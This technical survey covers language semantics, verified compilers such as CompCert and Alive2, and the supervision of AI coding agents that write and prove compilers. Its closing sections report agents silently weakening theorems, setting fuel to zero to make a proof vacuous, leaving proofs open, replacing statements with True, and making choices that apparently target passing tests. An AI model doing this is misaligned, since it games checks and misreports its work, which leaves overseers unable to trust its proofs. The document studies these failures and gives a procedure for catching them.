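In March 2025 the Wasm Community Group voted to adopt SpecTec for future editions, although several parts were still incomplete. The interpreter relied on an older program to decode and type-check its input, so the tests had checked only the rules for execution. The soundness proof built on the generated definitions covered only Wasm 1.0. The section on numeric operations, which defines the addition and division in the midpoint, was still handwritten. Rossberg also describes early work on generating tests from the rules, for example by taking an instruction's typing rule and trying every interesting combination of types and operands.

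Wasm 2.0 became official in December 2024, almost three years after its designers finished it. Rossberg (2025) reports in *Wasm 2.0 Completed* that the Working Group was moving to an "evergreen" standard with continuing updates. These updates make hand-copied rules even harder to maintain. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 as the first edition produced with SpecTec. It adds features such as 64-bit memories, garbage collection and exceptions (Rossberg, 2025). It also adds vector instructions whose results in some edge cases may vary between implementations, within a fixed set of choices. As with other unspecified behaviour, a proof has to cover every choice, unless the program runs under the new deterministic profile, which prescribes a single result for every instruction.

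### Having a language model draft the rules

Rossberg stresses that SpecTec is not AI, and argues that a technology prone to hallucination is the wrong tool when the goal is accuracy. However, a model can draft a semantics without the draft being treated as final. *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026) concerns a small functional language with occurrence typing, in which a test such as "is x a number?" changes the type of x in the code that follows. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, used a draft technical report to produce the first Lean version of the type system, the operational semantics and the soundness proof. People and AI systems then revised the Lean version, which is now about 3,600 lines long.

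Lean's kernel checks the proof, but not whether the rules in the file match those in the paper. The researchers therefore compared the definitions and theorem statements with the paper themselves. The only notable difference they report is in how the Lean version represents variables. This comparison is necessary, but it is much less work than checking the proofs.

The model had mathematical rules to start from. A draft based on the C standard would be harder to check, because many questions about memory have no agreed answer to compare it with. But the tests in the procedure above work on any rules, whoever wrote them. The tests should come from an existing suite or from real implementations, since a model that writes both the rules and the tests may misread the standard the same way in both.

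### Having a language model apply the rules

A model that could follow any set of semantic rules could run programs in languages that have no interpreter. PLSemanticsBench, the benchmark by Thimmaiah and colleagues cited earlier, tests this ability in eleven models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini, o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, QwQ 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and three DeepSeek models. Most could match a formal rule with its English description almost perfectly, so the notation itself was not the obstacle to following the rules.

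The earlier results were for short programs adapted by hand. The table adds the translated and the randomly generated programs, which are much longer. It gives the percentage of correct final states under the small-step rules, first with the usual operators and then with their meanings exchanged:

| Programs | Median lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand | 19 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 79 | 98 → 7 |
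| Translated | 106 | 94 → 87 | 95 → 65 | 82 → 4 |
| Generated | 794 | 69 → 39 | 55 → 17 | 15 → 0 |

In their summary, Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy of up to 90%, which falls by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules change or the programs get more complex, though some individual drops are larger. Accuracy fell less with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar symbols given new meanings. When letters from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators, QwQ 32B still got 86% of the short programs right, so it was able to use the rules.

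A high score under the usual rules is poor evidence that a model is following them, because GPT-5-mini also scored 100% on the short programs when it received no rules. On the generated programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better without the rules (73%) than with them (69%). The generated programs have far more code and more tangled dependencies between variables than the translated programs, but they take only slightly more steps to run (a median of 190 against 180), so the length of a run doesn't explain the low scores on them. The researchers asked for traces of only the short programs, and only four models ever produced a complete and correct one.

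In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) set an easier task that needs no trace. A model receives the rules and a program and must decide whether the program runs without error and, if not, name the rule it violates. They took 491 valid programs from the benchmark and made five faulty versions of each, with a division by zero, a remainder by zero, an undeclared variable, or a "break" or "continue" outside any loop. They tested only models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Qwen and Ministral 3 families.

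The strongest model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, answered correctly for 98% of the short programs and 90% of the generated ones under the standard small-step rules. With exchanged operators, these figures fell to 71% and 57%. Under the exchanged rules, 3045 * 0 is a division by zero, which a model could easily miss. Some failures were minor, as when DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder by zero but cited the number of the neighbouring rule. More often, the models declared a faulty program valid. This accounted for 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's 822 mistakes on the translated programs. Five in six programs were faulty, which gave more chances for this mistake than for the opposite one, but the model still accepted about one faulty program in seven.

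Newer models may do better on both tasks, but high scores on ordinary Python or C would not show that a model can analyze code in which familiar symbols have unfamiliar meanings. Such code is common because many languages let programmers redefine operators. Thimmaiah and colleagues give a Python class in which + subtracts, so adding 10 and 3 yields 7. For such code, an interpreter generated from the rules is still safer than a model. A model that reviews code is more useful if it has to supply an input on which the program fails, because anyone can run the program on that input. A report that a program has no errors cannot be checked with a single run, so it needs a proof.

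## Proving that a compiler preserves meaning

The proof is about a program's source code, but the processor runs the code that a compiler produces from it. If the compiler has a bug, a program with a valid proof can still give wrong answers. In 1995 the makers of Nullstone, a test suite for C, reported integer division defects in twelve of twenty commercial compilers. The manual for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, quotes the report.

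### The theorem

Let S be a source program and C its compiled version. A behaviour is everything an outside observer can notice: the inputs and outputs in order, and whether the program ends, runs forever or goes wrong by reaching an undefined operation. Running time and memory use don't count. S ⇓ B means that B is a possible behaviour of S.

It may seem natural to require that S and C have exactly the same behaviours. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives two reasons why this is too strict. The C language leaves the order of evaluation open and a compiler picks one order, so the compiled program has fewer behaviours than the source. A compiler may also drop a division by zero whose result the program never uses, and then S goes wrong but C doesn't. The usual theorem allows for both:

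```
If S cannot go wrong, then for every B:   C ⇓ B  implies  S ⇓ B
```

This is refinement, which means the compiled program can do only what the source program allows. The theorem applies only when the compiler produces code, so a compiler that rejects every program satisfies it, and Leroy calls such a compiler "verified, although useless".

Proofs about the observable behaviour of the source carry over to the compiled code. If S cannot go wrong and all its behaviours meet a specification, the behaviours of C meet it too, because they are among those of S. The postcondition of the division program is about the final values of q and r, so it carries over only if the program outputs them.

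### How a correct compiler can delete an overflow check

This C function adds 1 to x, and its first line is an attempt to catch overflow:

```
int next(int x) {
    if (x + 1 < x) return -1;
    return x + 1;
}
```

A compiler may delete the first line, just as it may delete the test x + 1 > x. The versions with and without that line can differ only when x = 2,147,483,647, where the source program has undefined behaviour and the theorem doesn't constrain the compiled code. In that case the shorter version will probably return −2,147,483,648, so the programmer loses the check in the only case it was written for. Testing x == INT_MAX before adding avoids the problem because the comparison can't overflow.

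*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from Google's Native Client, which isolates untrusted code. A routine rewrite introduced the expression 1<<32 into the source on a platform with 32-bit integers. That shift is undefined in C, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

CompCert has to keep the check in `next`. Its semantics of C makes signed overflow wrap around, so the program has a defined result for every `x`, and deleting the check would change the result for one value of `x`. The theorem has the same form for both compilers, but the optimizations it permits depend on the source semantics.

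CompCert's current theorem also guarantees that the compiled program can depart from the source only after the source reaches an undefined operation, as *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains. In that project, coding agents ported the compiler to Lean (see "Supervising AI agents that write and prove a compiler").

### Forward and backward simulation

Under the theorem, every behaviour of the compiled program C must also be a behaviour of the source program S. A backward simulation proves this directly by matching each step of C with zero or more steps of S. This is awkward because one source step usually becomes several machine steps, and the states between them have no counterpart in S. A forward simulation shows that C can match each step of S. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) calls forward simulations generally easier to prove but less informative, since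 C could have additional, unwanted behaviours.

If C is deterministic and its inputs are fixed, it has only one behaviour, so the forward proof is enough. Suppose S cannot go wrong and C ⇓ B. S has some behaviour B', and the forward simulation gives C ⇓ B'. Since C has only one behaviour, B = B', so S ⇓ B.

According to *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024), all of CompCert's semantics are deterministic except some for the source language, and the deterministic ones come with forward simulations. A forward simulation would fail for the step that chooses one evaluation order for the C program, because the compiled program can't reproduce every order the source allows.

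To prove a forward simulation, one chooses a relation ~ between source states and compiled states. It has to relate the initial states, and related final states must give the same result. The main work is to show, for every kind of source step:

```
If s1 ~ c1 and s1 → s2, then there is a c2 with c1 →* c2 and s2 ~ c2,
and both sides perform the same input and output.
```

Here →* means zero or more steps. Zero must be allowed because compilers remove useless code, but then the condition can hold even when the source runs forever and the compiled program ends. For example, if a compiler translates "while true do skip" into no code at all, zero steps of the compiled program match every step of the loop. CompCert's general simulation diagram, which *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) reproduces, rules this out with a measure on states. The measure must fall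 whenever the compiled program takes no step, and it can't fall forever. Proofs of total correctness use the same technique for loops.

Defining the relation takes most of the thought. When a compiler assigns variables to processor registers, Leroy's relation requires a variable to equal its register only while the variable is live, meaning that the program may still read its current value. Requiring equality for every variable at all times would be too strong, because two variables can share a register if the program never needs both at once. In x := a + b; y := x + 1, for instance, y can take over x's register if nothing reads x later.

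### Compiling an addition

Leroy dates the first published compiler proof to 1967. It covered arithmetic expressions compiled for a stack machine, and a machine-checked version followed in 1972. A compiler of that kind needs three lines for constants, variables and sums:

```
compile(n)       = push n
compile(x)       = load x
compile(E1 + E2) = compile(E1); compile(E2); add
```

The instruction push n puts the number n on top of the stack, and load x puts the value of x there. The instruction add removes the top two numbers and puts their sum in their place. For b + (q + 1), the compiler produces five instructions. With b = 2 and q = 3, they run as follows:

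| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| load b | 2 |
| load q | 3, 2 |
| push 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| add | 4, 2 |
| add | 6 |

Write v :: σ for the stack σ with v added on top. The compiler is correct if, for every expression E, state s and stack σ, running compile(E) from σ ends with ⟦E⟧(s) :: σ. The proof is by induction on E. A constant or variable takes one instruction, and the claim follows from what that instruction does. For E1 + E2, assume the claim for E1 and for E2, and follow the stack:

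```
start          σ
compile(E1)    ⟦E1⟧(s) :: σ                  claim for E1, with stack σ
compile(E2)    ⟦E2⟧(s) :: ⟦E1⟧(s) :: σ       claim for E2, with stack ⟦E1⟧(s) :: σ
add            (⟦E1⟧(s) + ⟦E2⟧(s)) :: σ      definition of add
```

By the denotational clause for +, the number on top is ⟦E1 + E2⟧(s), as required.

The claim has to cover every starting stack, even if we only care about the empty one. The value of E1 is already on the stack when the code for E2 begins, so an induction hypothesis about empty stacks would not apply.

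The proof fails if the machine's arithmetic doesn't match the source language's. For subtraction, the value of E2 is on top of the stack, so the machine must subtract the top number from the one below. If it subtracts the other way round, 7 − 2 becomes −5 and the last line of the proof fails. That line also fails for addition if the machine wraps at 32 bits while the source language has unbounded integers.

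### CompCert

CompCert repeats this kind of argument for nearly all of C. Its proved part starts from a syntax tree of the program and passes through eight intermediate languages on the way to assembly code:

| Language | What changes on the way into it |
|---|---|
| Clight | Expressions lose their side effects |
| C#minor | Operations no longer depend on types, and memory accesses become explicit |
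| Cminor | Simple variables whose address the program never takes move out of memory |
| CminorSel | The target processor's combined instructions replace simpler operations |
| RTL | Each function becomes a graph of instructions with unlimited temporary variables |
| LTL | Temporaries get registers or places on the stack |
| Linear | The graph becomes a list of instructions with labels and jumps |
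| Mach | Stack storage gets its exact layout |
| Asm | Assembly instructions for the chosen processor |

Each language has its own semantics. Some of the 15 passes translate programs from one language to the next, and others optimise within a language. Each pass has its own proof. If one program refines a second and the second refines a third, the first refines the third, so the separate proofs combine into a single theorem.

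The version Leroy described in 2009 had 42,000 lines of Rocq, not counting comments and blank lines, and took about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the semantics 10% and the proofs 76%. Wang and colleagues count 149,038 lines in the 154 modules of version 3.17 that they ported.

The manual estimates that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms now have proofs, including all optimisations and all code generation. The parser also has a proof. The unproved parts include the preprocessor, the elaboration step that adds types and simplifies the source, the assembler and the linker. Some of these, preprocessing in particular, have no mathematical specification to prove them against.

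The proof also relies on tools outside the compiler. Rocq translates the proved code into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler makes it executable. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, but think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit one by accident. Handwritten OCaml helpers are a subtler risk. Rocq assumes that a helper always gives the same result for the same argument, as a mathematical function does, but OCaml code can count its calls and return a different number each time. Monniaux and Boulmé construct an example in which Rocq proves that a value is true but the running program computes false.

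CakeML, a verified compiler for a language based on Standard ML, closes several of these gaps. Its proof, written in the proof assistant HOL4, covers compilation from program text to machine code, so the compiler needs no separate assembler. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, producing a machine-code version without an unverified translation like the one through OCaml.

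CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC and about 10% slower than GCC's at its first optimisation level. CompCert has no loop optimisations yet, so programs with many matrix computations perform worse. Its main users write safety-critical software. In March 2026, CompCert's news page announced the compiler's qualification for a flight computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional aircraft. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), a statement by the company that sells the compiler, calls this the first time using a compiler has earned certification credit for critical avionics software. The credit lets formal verification of the source code replace some tests of the compiled code.

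### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, the random program generator that Memarian and colleagues later used on Cerberus. Csmith generates C programs that end by printing a checksum of their global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers, they suspected the ones in the minority.

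Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour in C99 so that each program it generates has a single correct result. It analyses each program while generating it and discards unsafe fragments. It also wraps arithmetic in functions that check for overflow.

The study reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. All eleven compilers crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Turning off the optimiser didn't always prevent wrong code. At every optimisation level, one version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu miscompiled a function that compares 1 with 255, so that 1 came out greater.

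CompCert was among the eleven. Six of its bugs silently produced wrong code, and all six were in the unproved front end. One made the compiled code return 0 for the expression -1 <= (1 && x), which is always true in C. Leroy later extended the proved part to cover the conversions involved. Two more bugs came from the semantics of PowerPC assembly, which didn't limit the size of a number that the processor stores in 16 bits. The proof was valid for those semantics, but they didn't match the real processor, so CompCert could emit an instruction with the offset −44,432, which doesn't fit in 16 bits. The assembler rejected these instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

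After these corrections, about six processor-years of testing found no wrong code from CompCert's development version of early 2011. Every other compiler tested had optimisation bugs, but CompCert showed none. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so the result does not cover those features. More recent bugs have also occurred outside the proved part. The release notes for CompCert 3.17, from February 2026, list fixes to two earlier steps, the elaboration of switch statements and compile-time evaluation.

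### Checking each translation

LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and many other compilers, had about 2.6 million lines of C++ in 2021 and changes constantly, so nobody is likely to prove all of it correct. Translation validation checks the compiler's output instead. It is also called credible compilation when the compiler supplies evidence for the checker. A validator takes a source program and its translation and returns "true" only if it can establish that the translation is a refinement of the source. Whether a translation is correct is undecidable in general, so any validator will fail to accept some correct translations.

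If the validator itself is proved correct, the guarantee is as strong as a verified compiler's. CompCert uses this method for register allocation. The algorithm that assigns registers is hard to prove correct, so CompCert leaves it unverified and checks each assignment with a verified validator. If the check fails, CompCert stops with an error. In Leroy's 2009 version, the main condition was that two variables live at the same time never share a location.

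### LLVM's undef and poison values

Front ends such as Clang translate programs into LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), and most optimisations work on the IR. Its semantics has two special values for operations without a proper result.

The value undef stands for any value of its type and may differ each time the program reads it. Reading uninitialised memory gives undef. If a is undef, a + a can be odd, because the two reads can differ, whereas 2 × a is always even. An optimiser may therefore replace a + a with 2 × a, which only removes possible results, but it must not replace 2 × a with a + a, which adds new ones.

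The value poison marks an error that has not yet made the program's behaviour undefined. An addition with the flag nsw ("no signed wrap") gives poison if it overflows, and arithmetic on poison gives poison again. Branching on poison is undefined behaviour, like dividing by zero. Delaying undefined behaviour in this way allows more optimisations. Suppose a loop computes x + 1 on every pass and x never changes. An optimiser can avoid repeating the addition by moving it before the loop. If overflow were immediately undefined, this would be wrong whenever the loop runs zero times, since the original program never performs the addition. With poison, the early addition is safe as long as nothing uses its result.

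A third construct, the `freeze` instruction, turns `undef` or `poison` into an arbitrary but fixed value. If `f` is the result of freezing `a`, then `f + f` is always even.

### Alive2

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator for this IR. The validator translates the original and optimised versions of a function into formulas, then uses the SMT solver Z3 to search for an input on which the optimised version can do something the original doesn't allow. The optimised version may be more defined than the original, so any value may replace poison, a particular value may replace undef, and anything may replace undefined behaviour.

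One of the bugs it found concerned a sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, in which every addition had the nsw flag. To use the processor's vector instructions, LLVM computed a + c and b + d at the same time and then added the two results, again with nsw. If a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the original order gives running totals of 0, 100 and 0, all within the range from −128 to 127. In the new order, a + c is 200, which overflows, so the result is poison instead of 0. The fix was to drop the flag from the optimised code.

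Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite, which has about 36,000 functions that test optimisations of the IR. They found 121 violations of refinement, though 15 were errors in Alive2 or tests that fail by design under an outside tool. Another 43 were optimisations that went wrong when a value was undef, and 18 introduced a branch on undef or poison. The tests had been passing because they compare LLVM's output with expected text, which was itself wrong. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed when the paper appeared. The slides *A decade verifying LLVM* report more than 100 miscompilation bugs found with these tests.

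For some violations, it wasn't obvious which part of LLVM was wrong, because the English reference for the IR was vague. It didn't specify the result of select, an instruction that chooses between two values, when an input is poison. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible answers, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. Each part could be correct under the answer it relied on, but the combination still miscompiled real programs.

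For example, LLVM replaced "if x then y else false" with "x and y". This is wrong because when x is false and y is poison, the original gives false but the replacement gives poison. This error caused most of the violations that appeared when Lopes and colleagues compiled five applications.

The work led to eight patches to the LLVM reference, five of them by the Alive2 team, which clarified pointer arithmetic among other things. Alive2 also guided the decision to make branching on undef officially undefined, which made several existing optimisations unambiguously wrong. *Alive2 Part 2*, a blog post about the same tests, mentions bugs that developers could not fix straight away because the community had not yet agreed on the right semantics.

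### Choosing between a proof and a checker

CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler accepts, while Alive2's results cover only the functions it has checked. In the five applications, LLVM's optimisations changed functions about 24,400 times. Alive2 proved 5,364 of these changes correct and found 84 wrong. More than half involved features it didn't support, and it ran out of time on most of the rest. These figures are from 2021, and Alive2's coverage may have grown since.

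A successful check is also weaker than CompCert's theorem. Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a limit, so it can miss an error that appears in a later iteration. When Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 known LLVM bugs, it found 29. One of the seven it missed needed about 65,000 loop iterations to appear. Neither Alive2 nor Z3 has a correctness proof, and the team found six bugs in Z3 that could have made it give wrong answers.

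The two methods also fail differently. In a verified compiler, the developer of a wrong optimisation can't finish its proof, so the problem appears before any user runs the compiler. The developer still has to work out whether the optimisation is wrong or the proof needs a better idea. Alive2 can produce a concrete input on which the optimised function misbehaves, which is much easier to act on. If Alive2 times out, however, the translation may or may not be correct. If a verified compiler does produce wrong code, the likely sources are its unproved parts and the semantics.

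For a compiler of LLVM's size, Alive2 took far less work to build than a CompCert-style proof would. It has about 23,000 lines of C++ and required no changes to LLVM, whereas each new CompCert optimisation needs its own proof or a verified validator. However, Alive2 has to check every program separately, and validating the optimisations of the database SQLite took more than six hours on an eight-core machine. Proofs are also getting quicker to write. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how a language model, with some human guidance, wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq proof for one pass of the compiler CertiCoq in days, while a closely related proof had taken human experts months.

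## Supervising AI agents that write and prove a compiler

A coding agent is a language model that writes code or proofs, runs tools on them and revises its work. In 2026 coding agents wrote whole compilers, some with proofs. Nobody can read everything they produce, so a supervisor has to decide what to read and what to leave to tests or a proof checker.

### A C compiler with tests and no proof

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V.

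Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because an agent works towards passing whatever tests it is given. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files that the agents' compiler had compiled, and recompiling some of them with GCC narrowed it down. This let each agent work on a different bug.

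The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most test suites, including GCC's torture tests, but it can't build every project. Even with all optimisations on, it generates less efficient code than GCC does with none. Linux on x86 needs some 16-bit code to start. The compiler calls GCC to generate this code, because its own version took over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke old ones.

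Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler's source code in *The Claude C Compiler* and called it a "competent textbook implementation" with nothing new in its design. Several choices looked like attempts to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, and the bug tracker seemed to confirm that the compiler did worse on other programs, which a proof would also cover.

### Axon and its three theorems

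Rinard (2026) used proof to supervise an AI agent as it wrote the compiler described in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote all of Axon in 34 days, including the source language, its semantics, the compiler and the proofs. Theorems and their proofs make up 30,997 of the 38,188 lines of Lean. Rinard did not check the proofs or the code they cover.

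The source language is much smaller than C. It has numbers, truth values, one-dimensional arrays, "if", "while" and commands for printing, but no procedures. The compiler first splits each expression into single operations, so that x := a + b × c becomes t := b × c; x := a + t. It then optimises this simpler code and translates it into ARM assembly. Three kinds of theorem connect the source program to the assembly program:

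- Refinement: whatever the assembly program does, the source program can do too. If the assembly program halts, the source program's variables have the same final values in both.
- Characterisation: the assembly program can only halt, stop with a division by zero, stop with an array access out of bounds, or run forever.
- Totality: every well-formed source program compiles.

Axon's refinement theorems cover the four outcomes one by one. Without the characterisation theorem, an assembly program could have some other outcome, such as getting stuck halfway, and no refinement theorem would apply. Totality rules out a useless compiler that rejects every program.

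Anyone relying on these theorems has to read their statements, the source semantics (about 200 lines) and the machine model (about 500 lines). The parser and the program that prints the assembly have no proofs and add about 1,200 lines. This is a small fraction of the project, but Rinard scanned these parts without auditing them rigorously.

### Why the optimisations have certificates

Axon has simulation proofs for splitting expressions and for generating assembly. For most optimisations it uses translation validation instead. An optimisation produces a new program and a certificate, which lists facts that should hold at particular points in the old and new programs. A small example of the idea is:

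```
original      x := 5;  y := x + 1
optimised     x := 5;  y := 6
certificate   after the first assignment, x = 5 in the original;
              x and y always have the same values in both programs
```

The checker confirms that x = 5 after x := 5, and that x + 1 is then 6, so y gets the same value in both programs. A Lean proof guarantees that the checker accepts only correct optimisations. If the checker rejects an optimisation, Axon keeps the previous program, so compilation still succeeds.

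Certificates suit optimisations because programmers often change optimisations. The agent once suggested a new way to choose which variables stay in registers, which made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. It wrote the change in minutes, and no proof needed updating. Certificates also make it safe to use an optimisation that is sometimes wrong. An early version of one optimisation assumed that if a loop assigns a constant to a variable, the variable has that value throughout the loop, which is false if the loop sets x to 1 and later to 2. The checker rejected the optimisation for such loops and allowed it for others.

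The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, compared with about 1,350 lines for all the optimisations together. It also slows compilation. The slowest benchmark took 103 seconds to compile with optimisations and about one second without. Even so, Rinard later compared the two approaches on three optimisations and found that full proofs took substantially more work than certificates. The agent also chose slower algorithms to make the full proofs easier, so the versions with certificates often ran faster despite the checking.

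### What tests, certificates and proofs caught

All three methods found faults in Axon:

| Found by | Fault |
|---|---|
| Test | The code for remainders overwrote a number it still needed |
| Test | The array-bounds check branched on the wrong value |
| Test | The compiler used register x18, which macOS reserves |
| Certificate | The loop optimisation assumed that a variable had only one value |
| Certificate | After removing an assignment, the optimiser claimed that the variable still had the assigned value |
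| Proof | Copying a floating-point variable from the stack to a register produced no code |
| Proof | The search for variables that need storage skipped some Boolean expressions |
| Proof | An integer and a truth value could share one machine register |

Nearly any test of remainders would expose the first fault. The compiler calculates the remainder of 7 divided by 2 as 7 − 3 × 2, where 3 is the quotient. If the quotient overwrites the 7, the result is 3 − 3 × 2 = −3 instead of 1. The missing copy is harder to find by testing because it matters only when one variable is on the stack and the other is in a register.

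Tests took the agent almost no time, while searching for proofs took most of the project. New features were therefore usually ready well before their proofs, and Axon was unverified for most of the 34 days.

### Faults in the machine model

The register fault could have remained even after a complete proof. Axon's machine model describes the processor's hardware, on which x18 is an ordinary register. The rule against using it comes from the operating system, so it had no obvious place in the model. A test exposed the fault when Axon's output differed from a reference program's. The compiler now has a check that keeps variables out of x16, x17 and x18.

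Floating-point arithmetic shows a different problem, because there the model is wrong. ARM processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once at the end. Axon's model defines it as a multiplication followed by an addition, with rounding after each. The results can differ, as an example with three significant digits shows:

```
1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02      exact product: 1.0201

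rounding twice          1.02 − 1.02   = 0
rounding once           1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001
```

One of Axon's optimisations replaces a separate multiplication and addition with this instruction. The proof that this preserves the result is valid in the model, but the optimised program may print a different number on a real processor. With a correct model, the proof would fail, and either the language would have to allow both results or the compiler would have to drop the optimisation.

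Tests on real hardware can expose either fault if they include a suitable case, but more proof work would not. For the multiplication, a suitable case uses numbers for which the two ways of rounding give different results.

### Adapting a human proof

Simulation proofs like Axon's consist mostly of routine cases. Some compiler passes need a less obvious argument, and an agent proving these benefits from an existing proof to imitate. Zoe Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes one such pass in CertiRocq (formerly CertiCoq), a verified compiler for Rocq's own programming language. The pass names every intermediate result, which puts the program in administrative normal form (ANF). For example, `f (g x)` becomes `let t = g x in let r = f t in r`.

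The template was a proof about a related pass, which translates programs into continuation-passing style (CPS). In CPS a function passes its result to another function, the continuation, instead of returning it. Human experts took several months to write that proof, which has 5,294 lines. Claude Code produced the ANF proof in about 96 hours. The parts of the ANF proof add up to 7,783 lines, though the paper sometimes gives the total as about 6,000. The comparison of times favours the agent, since the human experts also had to invent the method. Paraskevopoulou did not record the hours spent on supervision.

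Plain simulation fails for CPS because the translation adds function calls that the source program doesn't have. In simplified form, one source step looks like this:

```
source           f (2 + 3)  →  f 5

target, before   (fun m. compute 2 + 3 and pass it to m) f
target, after    compute 5 and pass it to f
needed           (fun m. compute 5 and pass it to m) f
```

A simulation proof requires the target to reach the translation of f 5, shown in the last line. But the target has already made its extra call, so it would have to take a step backwards. Names are also a problem, because two runs of the translation may choose different names for the same temporary variable. ANF avoids the extra calls but still has the naming problem.

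The human proof avoids both obstacles by using a logical relation. Like the relation in the adequacy proof for PCF, it compares functions by their results for related arguments. It relates one target program to another if, whenever the first returns a result, the second returns a related result. The relation includes a step count that falls at every function call, so its definition isn't circular. It holds in both directions between a program and the same program one step later, and the choice of names doesn't affect it. The relation is also transitive, so it can connect the target's actual state to the state in the last line above.

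The agent's first version of the main theorem omitted the code that runs after the translated expression. The theorem has to cover any such code, just as the proof for the stack compiler had to cover every starting stack. The agent corrected this after Paraskevopoulou pointed it out. It had earlier stalled on an abandoned partial proof of about 1,200 lines, and it made steady progress only when it started again from the CPS template.

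*Denotational Results in Compiler Correctness and Comparisons with Operational Approaches* (2026) reports correctness proofs, written in the proof assistant Agda, for one eight-pass compiler in five styles of semantics. Here too, Claude started from existing proofs, in this case the researchers' earlier Agda proofs, which included adequacy proofs and part of a proof for one compiler pass.

### When an agent changes the theorem

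The agent in the CertiRocq project also weakened a theorem without reporting it. The CPS proof uses fuel, a limit on the number of steps, to show that programs that never terminate still don't after translation. If the source program runs out of fuel, the target must also run out for some amount at least as large. This requirement fails for ANF because the translated program can take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and two in the target. The agent removed the lower bound on the target's fuel and set that fuel to zero in the proof. Every program runs out when given no fuel, so the new statement would hold even for a wrong translation.

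Rocq accepted the proof, and the change came to light only during work on the top-level theorem. The agent found the counterexample with three steps and two, but it couldn't repair the argument. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a later post by Paraskevopoulou, reports that language models eventually extended the proof to programs that run forever and to a richer source language. GPT-5.4 was considerably more effective at this than Claude.

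Rinard's agent behaved similarly when proofs became difficult. It weakened conclusions, added assumptions, or left part of a proof open with Lean's placeholder `sorry` and explained why that was acceptable. It also spent a long time on lemmas that were false or very hard to prove. Changing the compiler often solved the problem. In one case, the agent had trouble proving that temporary variables had the right types, and the proof became easy once the compiler recorded those types.

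Adding more agents makes such mistakes harder to notice. Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks under one expert. Their first review found 1,091 statements that the agents had replaced with True, which anyone can prove in one step. The project had still compiled without errors, partly because its main file imported none of the translated modules.

### A procedure for the supervisor

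The experience of these projects suggests the following procedure:

1. Read the semantics, the machine model and the main theorems before proof work starts, and store a copy that the agents can't edit.
2. Ask for a plan, and have the agent try out the doubtful parts first. Wang and colleagues identified 30 risks this way, including differences in how Rocq and Lean represent infinite data.
3. Run tests before attempting a proof, since a failed test costs less than a failed proof.
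4. Give each session one task that ends in a check.
5. Compare every proved statement with the stored copy, and list what the proof assumes. Lean's command `#print axioms` does this, and the name `sorryAx` in its output means that some part is still open.
6. If the agent keeps trying variations of a failed proof, ask it for a counterexample to the statement. If it finds none, ask why the proof is difficult and look for gaps in the explanation.
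7. Test the finished compiler on the real machine, including the parts without proofs.

Wang and colleagues automated much of step 5. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents compared the translations with the Rocq originals. After eleven broad rounds of review and further checks, the project froze 4,908 statements as targets. From then on, the system accepted a proof only if the statement matched its target exactly, existing definitions were unchanged, and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

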